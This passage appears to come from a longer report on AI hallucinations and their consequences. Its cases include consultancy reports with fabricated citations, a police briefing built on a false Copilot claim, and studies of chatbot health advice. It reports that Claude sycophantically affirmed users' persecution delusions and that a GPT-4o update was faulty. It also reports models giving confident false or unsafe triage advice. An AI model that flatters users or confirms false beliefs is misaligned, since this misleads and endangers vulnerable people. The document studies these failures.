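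Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that a Deloitte report for the government contained more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his own colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The errors were known by August, a month or two after publication, and Rudge took the story to the press. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, reported three academic references that do not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A new version appeared on the department's website on a Friday in October, just before a long weekend, with a rewritten reference list and without more than a dozen of the non-existent references and footnotes.

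Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to a partial refund. The department told CFO Dive that the refund was just over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract. Raconteur, a business magazine, later reported the refund as A$440,000, which was the value of the whole contract.

The firm's Canadian arm had a similar problem with a larger document. On 29 May 2025 the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which is short of nurses and doctors, released a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for about C$1.6 million. The announcement, Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025), describes staffing projections for 21 occupations over ten years and more than 100 recommendations. Almost six months passed before The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that the plan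 cited research papers that do not exist. (This Independent is a news outlet in the province, not the London newspaper.)

According to Fortune (2025), the plan based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on made-up papers. CTV News identified one of them as "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada", which was never published. Deloitte had cited it on the costs and benefits of hiring within the province instead of overseas.

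The government asked Deloitte to review the entire plan. Deloitte replied that AI had not written the plan but had helped support a small number of citations, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*. The Independent reported in *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* that the province's accounting regulator had opened an investigation after a resident complained. The regulator later said it would not investigate after all, according to FIPA, a Canadian group that campaigns on privacy and access to information.

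In late 2025, the Canadian firm of Ernst & Young (EY) published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. The report had no government client and carried the names of two partners and a senior manager. On 14 May 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, published a check of the report's sources. GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 references were hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). EY Canada withdrew the report and said that it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication", Information Age reported.

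GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding errors, but it published the links and titles it checked, so readers can repeat much of the work. Some of its labels go further than its evidence. *Chasing the Hallucinations* counts one reference as hallucinated because the link is dead, though GPTZero concedes that the publisher may have removed the article. Other findings are much stronger. The EY report values all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion on one page, and states that 30% to 50% of points go unused. On another page, it gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The report cites a non-existent Forbes article for the first valuation and a non-existent McKinsey report for the second.

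GPTZero traced the McKinsey reference to a blog post on a financial technology site. The post had cited the same false source six months before EY's report did, so a model or a person copied the reference from a page where it already looked like an ordinary citation.

A Canberra Times article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers cited EY's report. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on the report. Such an answer would be harder to catch than the false citations in *Mata*, because a user who checked the source would find a real document by a well-known firm.

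Press reports also disagreed about what GPTZero's score of 72% meant. Consulting.ca took it to mean that AI had written 72% of the report, while Raconteur described it as a 72% chance that AI had written all of it. Neither interpretation is needed to show that the references are false, and outsiders can check the references far more easily than the authorship.

### A football match that never took place

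West Midlands Police used a false statement from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, in advice about a football match. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A local safety advisory group had to consider whether Maccabi's supporters should attend, and relied on the police to assess the risk.

On 24 October the police gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report That Led to Ban* noted.

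Someone leaked the police report, and on 23 November The Sunday Times questioned its accuracy. The newspaper had spoken to the Dutch police, whom the force had consulted about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. By 1 December, 38 days after the advisory group received the report, members of parliament were asking the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the West Ham match had come from. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that his force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search, but six days later he wrote to say that the source had been Copilot.

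*Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, explains part of this confusion. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told Guildford about it at first. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after it had already asked him about AI once. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

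Microsoft told Gizmodo that it could not reproduce the error, and that Copilot provides linked citations and encourages users to review the sources. This describes how the product is meant to work, but the MPs' evidence about the Copilot query is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how confidently this reply was worded or whether it contained a warning or a link that the police ignored. The police stated the match as fact.

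The new acting chief constable suspended the use of Copilot until the force had a broader policy, according to Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*. A policy may help, but the committee had already concluded that the force failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received, only some of which came from AI.

### Did the errors change a decision?

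The advisory group decided on 16 October to exclude the Maccabi supporters, eight days before it received the report containing the West Ham match. For *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed recordings of the police's spoken briefings to the group on 7 and 16 October. Apart from a discrepancy about burned flags, he found neither briefing materially inaccurate in the way the written report was. The group therefore can't have based its original decision on the match.

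Other output from Copilot may have reached the police commanders before they recommended the ban. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, and a senior officer replied the next day with a letter about the disorder in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search, but did not say which ones. Cooke did not find those claims in the briefing on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

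The group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". This time it had the written report, including the West Ham match, and it kept the ban in place. The IOPC says this later report "underpinned" the ban. If the IOPC means the original decision, its account conflicts with Cooke's dates, but it could be true of the decision to keep the ban.

Even without Copilot, the report would have had serious faults. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and attributed only the match to AI. For example, the police claimed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 figure came from a match in Paris. Guildford later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but according to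 the Dutch, someone had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. Readers of a report like this cannot tell which mistakes came from a model.

Deloitte maintained that its conclusions in Canada were unaffected. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes the firm as saying it "firmly stands behind the recommendations". That could be true if consultants based the recommendations on real data and only then asked a model for supporting references, much as Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in *Mata* after he had settled on an argument. But if the model supplied a finding as well as its reference, the analysts had no evidence for that finding.

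A firm defending its work to a client has a strong reason to choose the first explanation. A better test would be for an independent reviewer to remove every false source and check what still supports each recommendation. The American appeals judges in the Wingate case objected that this step was missing.

Rudge took a stricter view of the Australian review. "You cannot trust the recommendations", he said in PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*, because they rested on a method that was flawed, non-expert and at first undisclosed. The false references suggest that nobody who knew the research checked the final draft. They don't prove that a recommendation is wrong, since a review of an automated penalty system could reach sound conclusions by inspecting the system. The invented court quotation is harder to dismiss as a formatting problem, because whether penalties are legal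 depends on what courts have actually said.

GPTZero found the influence of EY's report on the public difficult to measure, and no known decision depended on it. Of the people in these cases, the man with bromism is the one whose decision most plausibly depended on a model's answer. He already wanted to avoid salt, but he chose sodium bromide after using ChatGPT and ate it for three months. His case also has the least evidence of what the model said.

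### How a story becomes a database entry

Two public databases collect cases like these, and researchers and officials may mistake their totals for measurements. The AI Incident Database groups published accounts, which it calls reports, under numbered incidents. Members of the public can submit reports, and editors add notes. The bromide poisoning is Incident 1166 and has five reports, including an abridged copy of the article by Eichenberger and colleagues. The database's *West Midlands Police* page lists the football case as Incident 1400, with two reports.

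Counting reports would therefore give one man's poisoning two and a half times the weight of an error in advice about thousands of football supporters. The difference reflects how many accounts people added, not how much harm anyone suffered. Counting incidents avoids this problem, but it gives a 44-page report with 16 false references the same weight as a poisoning. LawDistrict's analysis of court filings, by contrast, counted every false citation separately, so a single filing could count many times.

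The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that links each event to news articles, classifies it as an incident or a hazard, and labels it by industry, people affected and type of harm. In the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), the summary and the reason for the classification both carry the label "AI generated". A notice warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as the organisation's official view.

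That warning is necessary here because the summary differs from the findings of the official inquiries. According to the summary, the police used Copilot to draft the report, and the false information led to the ban. The inquiries found that police officers compiled the report, that Copilot supplied some of its claims, and that the original ban came before the report. The monitor's AI-generated text states a disputed causal claim with no sign of doubt, and is arguably a confident error itself.

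The AI Incident Database is worded more cautiously, with "reportedly" in the titles of both incidents. But it still describes the police as relying on Copilot's output in the "ban decision", and dates the incident to 24 October, eight days after the ban. A researcher studying AI's effect on official decisions from these entries alone would probably count this as a decision that AI caused. A researcher who added the two databases' totals would also count the case twice, unless they noticed that the differently titled entries describe the same event.

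### Errors that nobody writes about

Each of these errors was discovered through unusual luck or effort. Rudge recognised his colleagues' names beside work they had not written, someone leaked the police report, and the poisoned man recovered enough to mention ChatGPT. If the false material had appeared only in a private memo, or the man had recovered without mentioning a chatbot, there would have been no story and no database entry.

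The Newfoundland case came out because journalists had just learned what to look for. In September 2025, Radio-Canada had reported false citations in the province's Education Accord, a plan for its schools. The Independent then found false citations in the health workforce plan, making it the second major policy paper in doubt within about two months. The health plan had been public since May but wasn't checked until the autumn, so the short gap between the two reports isn't evidence of a sudden rise in errors.

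Press coverage of an error also depends on who wants to publicize it. Going Concern, which published *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, learned about the EY case from a news release by a communications firm working for GPTZero. The website receives around a hundred releases a week and considers most of them worthless, but the firm wrote in this one's subject line that an EY report was 72% AI-generated. The famous company and simple number made the story easy to promote. A small accountancy practice that gave one client the wrong tax deadline would be much less likely to get coverage, even if the client lost money.

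An outsider can check a false reference, such as an invented court case, in minutes. The same workforce plan also forecasts staffing needs for 21 health occupations over ten years. If a model had introduced a mistake into one of those forecasts, nobody could have found it by searching for a title, and the province might not discover it until it had trained too few nurses. Invented sources are common in the press cases partly because models produce them and partly because outsiders can catch them more easily than other errors.

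GPTZero could produce something closer to a rate, because it runs an automated search of public reports from major consulting firms. However, it publishes its findings one report at a time. Based on this work, it calls false citations "endemic" in such reports. To support that claim, it would need to state how many reports it scanned and how many had no false references. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether EY's report is one bad result among ten or among ten thousand.

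In a survey by the Management Consultancies Association, a British trade association, 76% of firms reported using AI for research and gathering information, according to Raconteur. The few exposed reports would be a small share of all that work, but they put no upper limit on the number of errors, because consultants deliver much of their advice privately, to clients who may never check a footnote.

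Errors can be counted more reliably in academic publishing because researchers can search whole collections of papers, including those nobody complained about, instead of relying on the stories journalists choose. Raconteur also describes a study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers, after a twelvefold rise between 2023 and early 2026. That figure covers only references, so it doesn't include other errors, such as a wrong dose.

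## What users report to developers, and what they miss

Court records and press reports usually show what happened after an error, but often not what the model wrote. When a user presses the thumbs-down button under an answer, however, the developer can usually see the whole conversation but may never learn what the user did next. If the man who ate sodium bromide had pressed that button, OpenAI might have been able to find out what ChatGPT told him about salt, but he would first have had to realise that something was wrong.

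### How a complaint reaches the developer

The quickest way to report an error is the rating button, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user can mark a reply as a "Bad response", choose a reason, add a comment and attach files. ChatGPT users can pick an issue from a list, and OpenAI has a separate web form for content that may break its terms or the law. OpenAI's Model Quality team may also review reported websites and stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable ones. That could help if ChatGPT had repeated a false claim from a bad website, but less if it had invented the answer.

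Users who simply got a wrong answer receive less guidance. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* suggests using the thumbs-down button or sending an email. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that a model may express high confidence in incorrect answers and tells users to check important information, but mentions no way to report an error. Users can also file a support ticket, although the troubleshooting advice in OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* concerns technical faults such as failed uploads. Large customers may also be able to complain to an account manager, but those exchanges are private.

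Some users complain in public instead. In *How do you contact support to report a bug?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a business customer who had trouble extracting data from documents wrote that most support routes were "circular and end up going nowhere". One customer's experience can't show how OpenAI handles complaints in general, but people who expect no response have less reason to report the next error.

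When a user rates one answer, the developer receives much more than that answer. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. Google also collects the conversation. Trained staff review feedback, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train its models on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out of training.

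None of these help pages promises a reply or explains how a user can find out whether the answer was wrong. Separating feedback from the user's identity protects privacy but makes it harder for whoever investigates an error to warn the person who received it.

Privacy concerns may also discourage people from reporting errors. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if users have turned off the setting that saves their activity, sending feedback also gives the company the last 24 hours of their chats. In Google's office software, a report about a Gemini answer can include documents and emails the model used as context. A lawyer who notices a mistake in a summary of a client's contract may have good reason not to report it.

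Organisations have similar concerns, and developers let them restrict feedback. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch off the rating button for their staff. OpenAI leaves feedback from its testing page off by default for businesses that build on its models, and doesn't offer it to accounts that require OpenAI to keep no data. Google doesn't let users with school accounts, or some users with work accounts, add comments to their ratings. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says human reviewers won't see business users' queries in Gemini Notebook, even if those users rate the answers.

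These limits are sensible, since a hospital can't send a patient's records outside the hospital every time a nurse reports an error. But the limits probably mean developers hear less about errors in professional work than in private use.

### Why confident errors go unreported

Users can only report the errors they notice, and a confident answer gives them less reason to check. In *ChatGPT confidently provides unverified procedural information*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user points out that people who know enough about spreadsheets or phone settings can spot a wrong answer, but others may accept it. Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* quotes a user who checked some national income figures only because they seemed far too high. The figures were wrong, and the user wondered how many other false answers had gone unchecked. The user would probably not have checked a figure that was only 5%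 too high.

People often ask for advice because they don't know a subject well. A patient who asks about a drug interaction is less likely than a pharmacist to recognise a wrong answer and more likely to act on it, so the developer may get the error report from the pharmacist, who was in less danger.

Someone other than the user may also notice the error first. The airline's lawyers did in *Mata*, and Rudge did with Deloitte's Australian review, but neither had a conversation they could rate. The user may learn of the mistake much later, for example when they receive a penalty notice for a tax return filed after the real deadline. By then they may have deleted the chat, or may not connect the penalty with an answer they read months earlier.

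The number of complaints depends on how many errors a model makes, how many of them users notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers in a week. Users notice 40% of them and report 5% of those they notice, so the developer receives 20 complaints. A new version makes as many errors, but its wrong answers sound more plausible, so users notice only 10% of them. If they still report 5% of those, complaints fall to five. The developer might think errors had fallen by three-quarters, when they had only become harder to notice.

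### Complaints in app reviews

Many people use a language model through another company's app, and may complain in an app store instead of to the model's developer. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) looked for such complaints in about 3 million Google and Apple app store reviews of 90 AI apps. The reviews date from January 2022 to December 2024, so they concern older models. App makers also often don't disclose which model they use.

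The researchers searched the reviews for words such as "chatbot" and "answer", which left about 350,000 that seemed to discuss an AI feature. They then searched those for phrases such as "made up" and "makes no sense", which left about 20,000. A program scored each of these on its wording, topic, tone and star rating, and two researchers read the 1,000 with the highest scores. They found 350 that clearly reported a hallucination, which they defined broadly enough to include irrelevant replies and malformed images.

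The paper's headline figure of 1.75% is 350 reports of hallucinations divided by 20,000 reviews. The researchers read only 1,000 of those reviews, so the figure is correct only if none of the other 19,000 reported a hallucination. In the reviews they read, the share was 35%. The true share is probably between these figures, because a program chose the reviews that seemed most likely to report hallucinations. Elsewhere the paper describes the 1,000 as a random sample balanced by type of app. If that is correct, 35% would be the better estimate. The paper also says that 65% of the reviews its program prioritised were genuine reports, which doesn't match 350 out of 1,000.

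These percentages are shares of reviews that already contained words associated with errors, so they don't measure how often the apps make errors. A person who receives a hundred wrong answers may write one review or none.

Of the 350 reports, 38% concerned factual errors, 25% nonsensical or irrelevant output, and 15% fabricated information. The rest included contradictions, endless repetition and sudden changes of tone. Many of these faults were obvious without special knowledge, such as an avatar with three hands or a list of farm animals in response to a request for a science fiction plot. Even the paper's example of a factual error, a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England, was one the reviewer already knew was wrong. If the guide had instead given a believable but false visa rule, the user might not have complained until a border officer turned them away.

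Massenon and colleagues also found that reviews reporting hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. People who notice an error seem to dislike it, but some of the difference arose because the selection program gave extra points to reviews with low ratings and negative wording.

### False beliefs and good ratings

People who don't notice an error may rate the conversation highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation with an AI leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

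The team used other Claude models to classify the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs about the world. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received that rating.

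That figure differs from the share of conversations that contained an error, because the scale rates smaller faults, such as failing to correct a mistaken statistic, as mild. It also measures the potential for a false belief, whether or not the user formed one. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common problem was sycophancy, followed by false precision, where Claude made exact claims about things it couldn't know. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, Claude used emphatic phrases such as "CONFIRMED" when users claimed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

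The classifications are approximate. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a false belief. For example, some users said that Claude had opened their eyes, or made a decision based on the belief. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation. The researchers think this probably happens more often than they found, because people may not realise that they have been misled, and those who do may never return to the chat to say so.

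Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values received a much smaller share than average. Users often expressed regret in these conversations, for example when they had sent a message Claude wrote and then said that it didn't sound like them.

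This is what we would expect if people rate a conversation on what they know at the time. Someone whose false belief has just been confirmed thinks the answer was right, while someone who regrets a message knows the advice went badly. The study shows that a thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer was correct, and that a developer who reviewed only thumbs-down conversations would miss many of the cases where a user came to believe something false. It doesn't prove that users prefer false answers, because each rating covers a whole conversation and they may have liked another part of it. It also can't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

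Using ratings in training creates a further risk, as OpenAI found with a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would also favour disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set, so the reward model neither strongly favoured such replies nor reliably avoided them.

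### What developers can learn from complaints

Complaints are most useful for finding faults that a developer didn't know to look for. If three pharmacists report that a model confuses two drugs with similar names, the developer can use their full conversations to repeat the prompts, then try other pairs of names and add the failures to its tests. A few clear examples are enough to begin an investigation, even if hundreds of patients received the same wrong answer and didn't report it. Developers already use flagged conversations as a test set because they contain difficult questions from real people.

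Estimating how often a model makes errors is much harder. Dividing the number of complaints by the number of conversations gives only a complaint rate. To turn it into an error rate, the developer would need to know how often users leave feedback when they notice an error, and how many errors they miss. The developer can't learn even how often users leave feedback from the 500,000 rated conversations, because they are a sample of the feedback whose size the researchers chose.

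Changes in complaints over time are also hard to interpret. In the Claude feedback, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, especially around June. Sharma and colleagues noted that Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but they couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, the users, or the kind of people who left ratings. One possible explanation is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users send less feedback about those mistakes. Other problems then make up a larger share of the feedback, even if they are no more common than before.

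Developers can rely less on user reports by checking conversations that nobody has complained about. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. If a company chose the chats at random, it could estimate an error rate that didn't depend on which users had complained. But the reviewers would have to know the right answers or spend time looking them up. A reviewer with no medical training could easily approve a wrong dose that a patient had accepted.

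## Outside tests of professional and health questions

Independent researchers recruit experts to review models' replies, or choose questions whose answers they can look up, so that they don't have to rely on unqualified reviewers. They also keep every reply, including the good ones, so they can calculate the share that was wrong. But that share depends heavily on how they set up the test.

### How the set-up changes the result

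The choice of questions probably matters most. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, typed 15 popular Google search terms about phimosis (a tight foreskin) unchanged into four chatbots. By contrast, *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes* used 200 multiple-choice questions about diabetes in pregnancy. All six models scored fairly well and ChatGPT-5 scored highest, but some did worse on questions about treatment. Multiple-choice questions give the model the right answer among the options, which patients can't do when they ask for advice.

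Researchers also have to decide which version of a model to test and how to access it. Luo and colleagues used the public products on 1 July 2026 and recorded the model names displayed, such as GPT-5.5 for ChatGPT. Other researchers connect their own software directly to a model. This makes it easier to identify the exact version and repeat the test, but it may leave out features of the public app. Web search is one of the most important of these, because it lets a model look up rare facts instead of relying on its training.

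The result also depends on what graders count as an error. The earlier ibuprofen answer, which left out the risk of bleeding, would pass a check for false statements but fail a check for dangerous omissions.

Doctors can make that judgment, but they are slow and expensive, so many researchers use another language model as the grader. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a preprint about automated grading of medical answers, cites a study in which different models' scores barely agreed. Their agreement was about 0.04, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model was consistent with itself, so a researcher who used only one might never notice the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* instead uses a panel of models, which produced 35 scores for each of 2,849 answers, or 99,715 in total.

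### Health questions that invite misinformation

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that chatbots had failed half of a set of health questions, a figure from an audit in the journal BMJ Open by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. In February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. According to HealthDay (2026), the experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, for a total of 49.6%.

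TagTeam's headline, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, overstates the audit's findings, because a problematic answer isn't necessarily false. The audit's stricter category supports that claim for only one answer in five.

The experts rated 32% of answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions, which allow only a narrow range of replies. Open questions allow a wider range of answers, so there is more to get wrong. They are also closer to how people ask for advice.

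The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. This is the audit's most direct evidence about their confidence, but a chatbot can answer a question and still say that it is unsure, so we can't tell how many of the 124 problematic answers were confident errors. The chatbots' references had a median completeness of 40%, so they would have been little help to anyone checking the answers.

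Grok did worst, with 58% of its answers rated problematic, followed by ChatGPT with 52% and Meta AI with 50%. That leaves an average of 44% for Gemini and DeepSeek. Each chatbot gave only 50 answers, so the gap between Grok and Meta AI is four answers and could easily be chance.

The main objection to the audit is that it used prompts meant to provoke errors. Patient Safety Learning (2026) describes them as "designed to strain models toward misinformation or contraindicated advice", and Tiller himself called the approach adversarial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The 49.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail on ordinary health questions. *No-Harm-Jury* cites another evaluation in which physicians judged between 5% and 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. The two studies used different questions and definitions of a bad answer, so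 we can't attribute the whole gap to the provocative wording.

Still, provocative questions are realistic. Someone who has read that a supplement cures cancer is likely to ask about it, and may well phrase the question as if the claim were true. To measure the effect of the wording, researchers would need to ask the same model each question twice, once neutrally and once with the false assumption built in.

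The chatbots were also old by the time the audit came out. PsyPost lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (for Meta AI), Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022, and OpenAI had released newer models well before the researchers asked their questions. The audit is better evidence about the chatbots of early 2025 than about current ones.

### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

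OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test in Nature Medicine of how it handles triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai in New York, calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

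The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, ranging from minor conditions to emergencies. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. According to TechBriefly (2026), the team then ran every scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, which produced 960 conversations.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies it was tested on. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it told patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours, when they needed an emergency department. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but Ramaswamy said it struggled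 when the danger was less obvious, which is often when a patient most needs advice.

The tool also made the opposite mistake, sending roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Making it more cautious overall would catch more emergencies but send even more healthy people to a clinic, so OpenAI needs to make it better at telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones.

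In one scenario with signs of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait. A grader who marked only the explanation might have passed that reply, but a frightened patient could easily skip to the recommendation and see no sign of an emergency.

The 960 conversations cover only 60 medical problems, only some of which were emergencies. Repeating a scenario with a different insurance status doesn't add another disease, so the conversations provide less evidence than they seem to. The researchers also supplied the symptoms in writing, while real patients may leave out the important symptom or mention it only when asked. Measuring how much that matters requires experiments with people.

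OpenAI said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). This general statement doesn't answer the study's findings, and it offers little protection to a patient with chest pain, who may want to know only whether to go to hospital. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because many people have limited access to care.

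### Grading the severity of harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades each error by the harm it could do. A simple count of wrong answers would give a forgotten follow-up appointment the same weight as a fatal prescription. A later version of the preprint adds models from 2026.

The researchers started with 4,356 electronic consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. They prepared 100 cases in ten specialties from these, changing details so that nobody could identify the patients. Eight language models then suggested both sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 possible actions remained.

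Three doctors independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor shouldn't take it, so recommending it is an error. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe harm. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors agreed it was.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had suffered a serious reaction to an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt "a reasonable approach" and recommended going ahead, with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Its reply included advice to warn her about the high risk of a worse reaction, but no doubt about whether to recommend the treatment.

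Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The systems made at least one error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. Omissions are hard for a busy doctor to notice because an incomplete plan can be as confidently worded and orderly as a complete one.

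The researchers also calculated that an adviser who recommended nothing at all would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. Kalai and his co-authors proposed a scoring scheme that doesn't penalize "I don't know", but that answer can seriously harm a patient who has no quick access to a specialist. A medical model that abstained whenever it had any doubt therefore wouldn't necessarily be safer.

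Some of the omissions may be due more to the test than to the models. The automated grader often marked a step as missing if the reply implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which the doctor might not have seemed to be asking for. When the researchers told the general models to be complete, their scores improved. The same instruction lowered the clinical tools' scores, possibly because their makers had already tuned them with their own instructions.

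Wu and colleagues also made ten versions of every case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an item in the patient's history. All the systems did worse on these versions. So a doctor who gets good advice on one patient can't assume the model will do as well with a similar patient whose notes contain different irrelevant details.

The researchers graded the replies with two of Google's Gemini models, one to match each reply to the doctors' list and another to check the result. The grader's agreement with doctors was about 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the doctors' agreement with each other (0.78). Agreement was near zero in the study that *No-Harm-Jury* cites, probably because the task there was harder. Here, doctors had already decided which actions were harmful, so the grader only had to find them in the reply.

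For the overall ranking, a severe error counts as much as three moderate errors or 24 mild ones. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking stable, so they don't mean that a severe injury is exactly 24 times as bad as a mild one. The percentage of cases with severe errors doesn't depend on the weights, so it is easier to interpret.

These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the model's advice to the letter and added nothing, not how often patients were injured. The cases also came from outpatient consultations, which tend to be puzzling but not urgent, so they provide little evidence about emergencies like those in the ChatGPT Health study. When the researchers typed the 100 basic cases into the public versions of some products by hand, the scores were lower than those from a direct connection in every comparison they could make. They ran the two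 rounds of tests at slightly different times, which may explain part of the gap, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a published score applies to the app on its doctors' phones.

### Legal research and legal drafting

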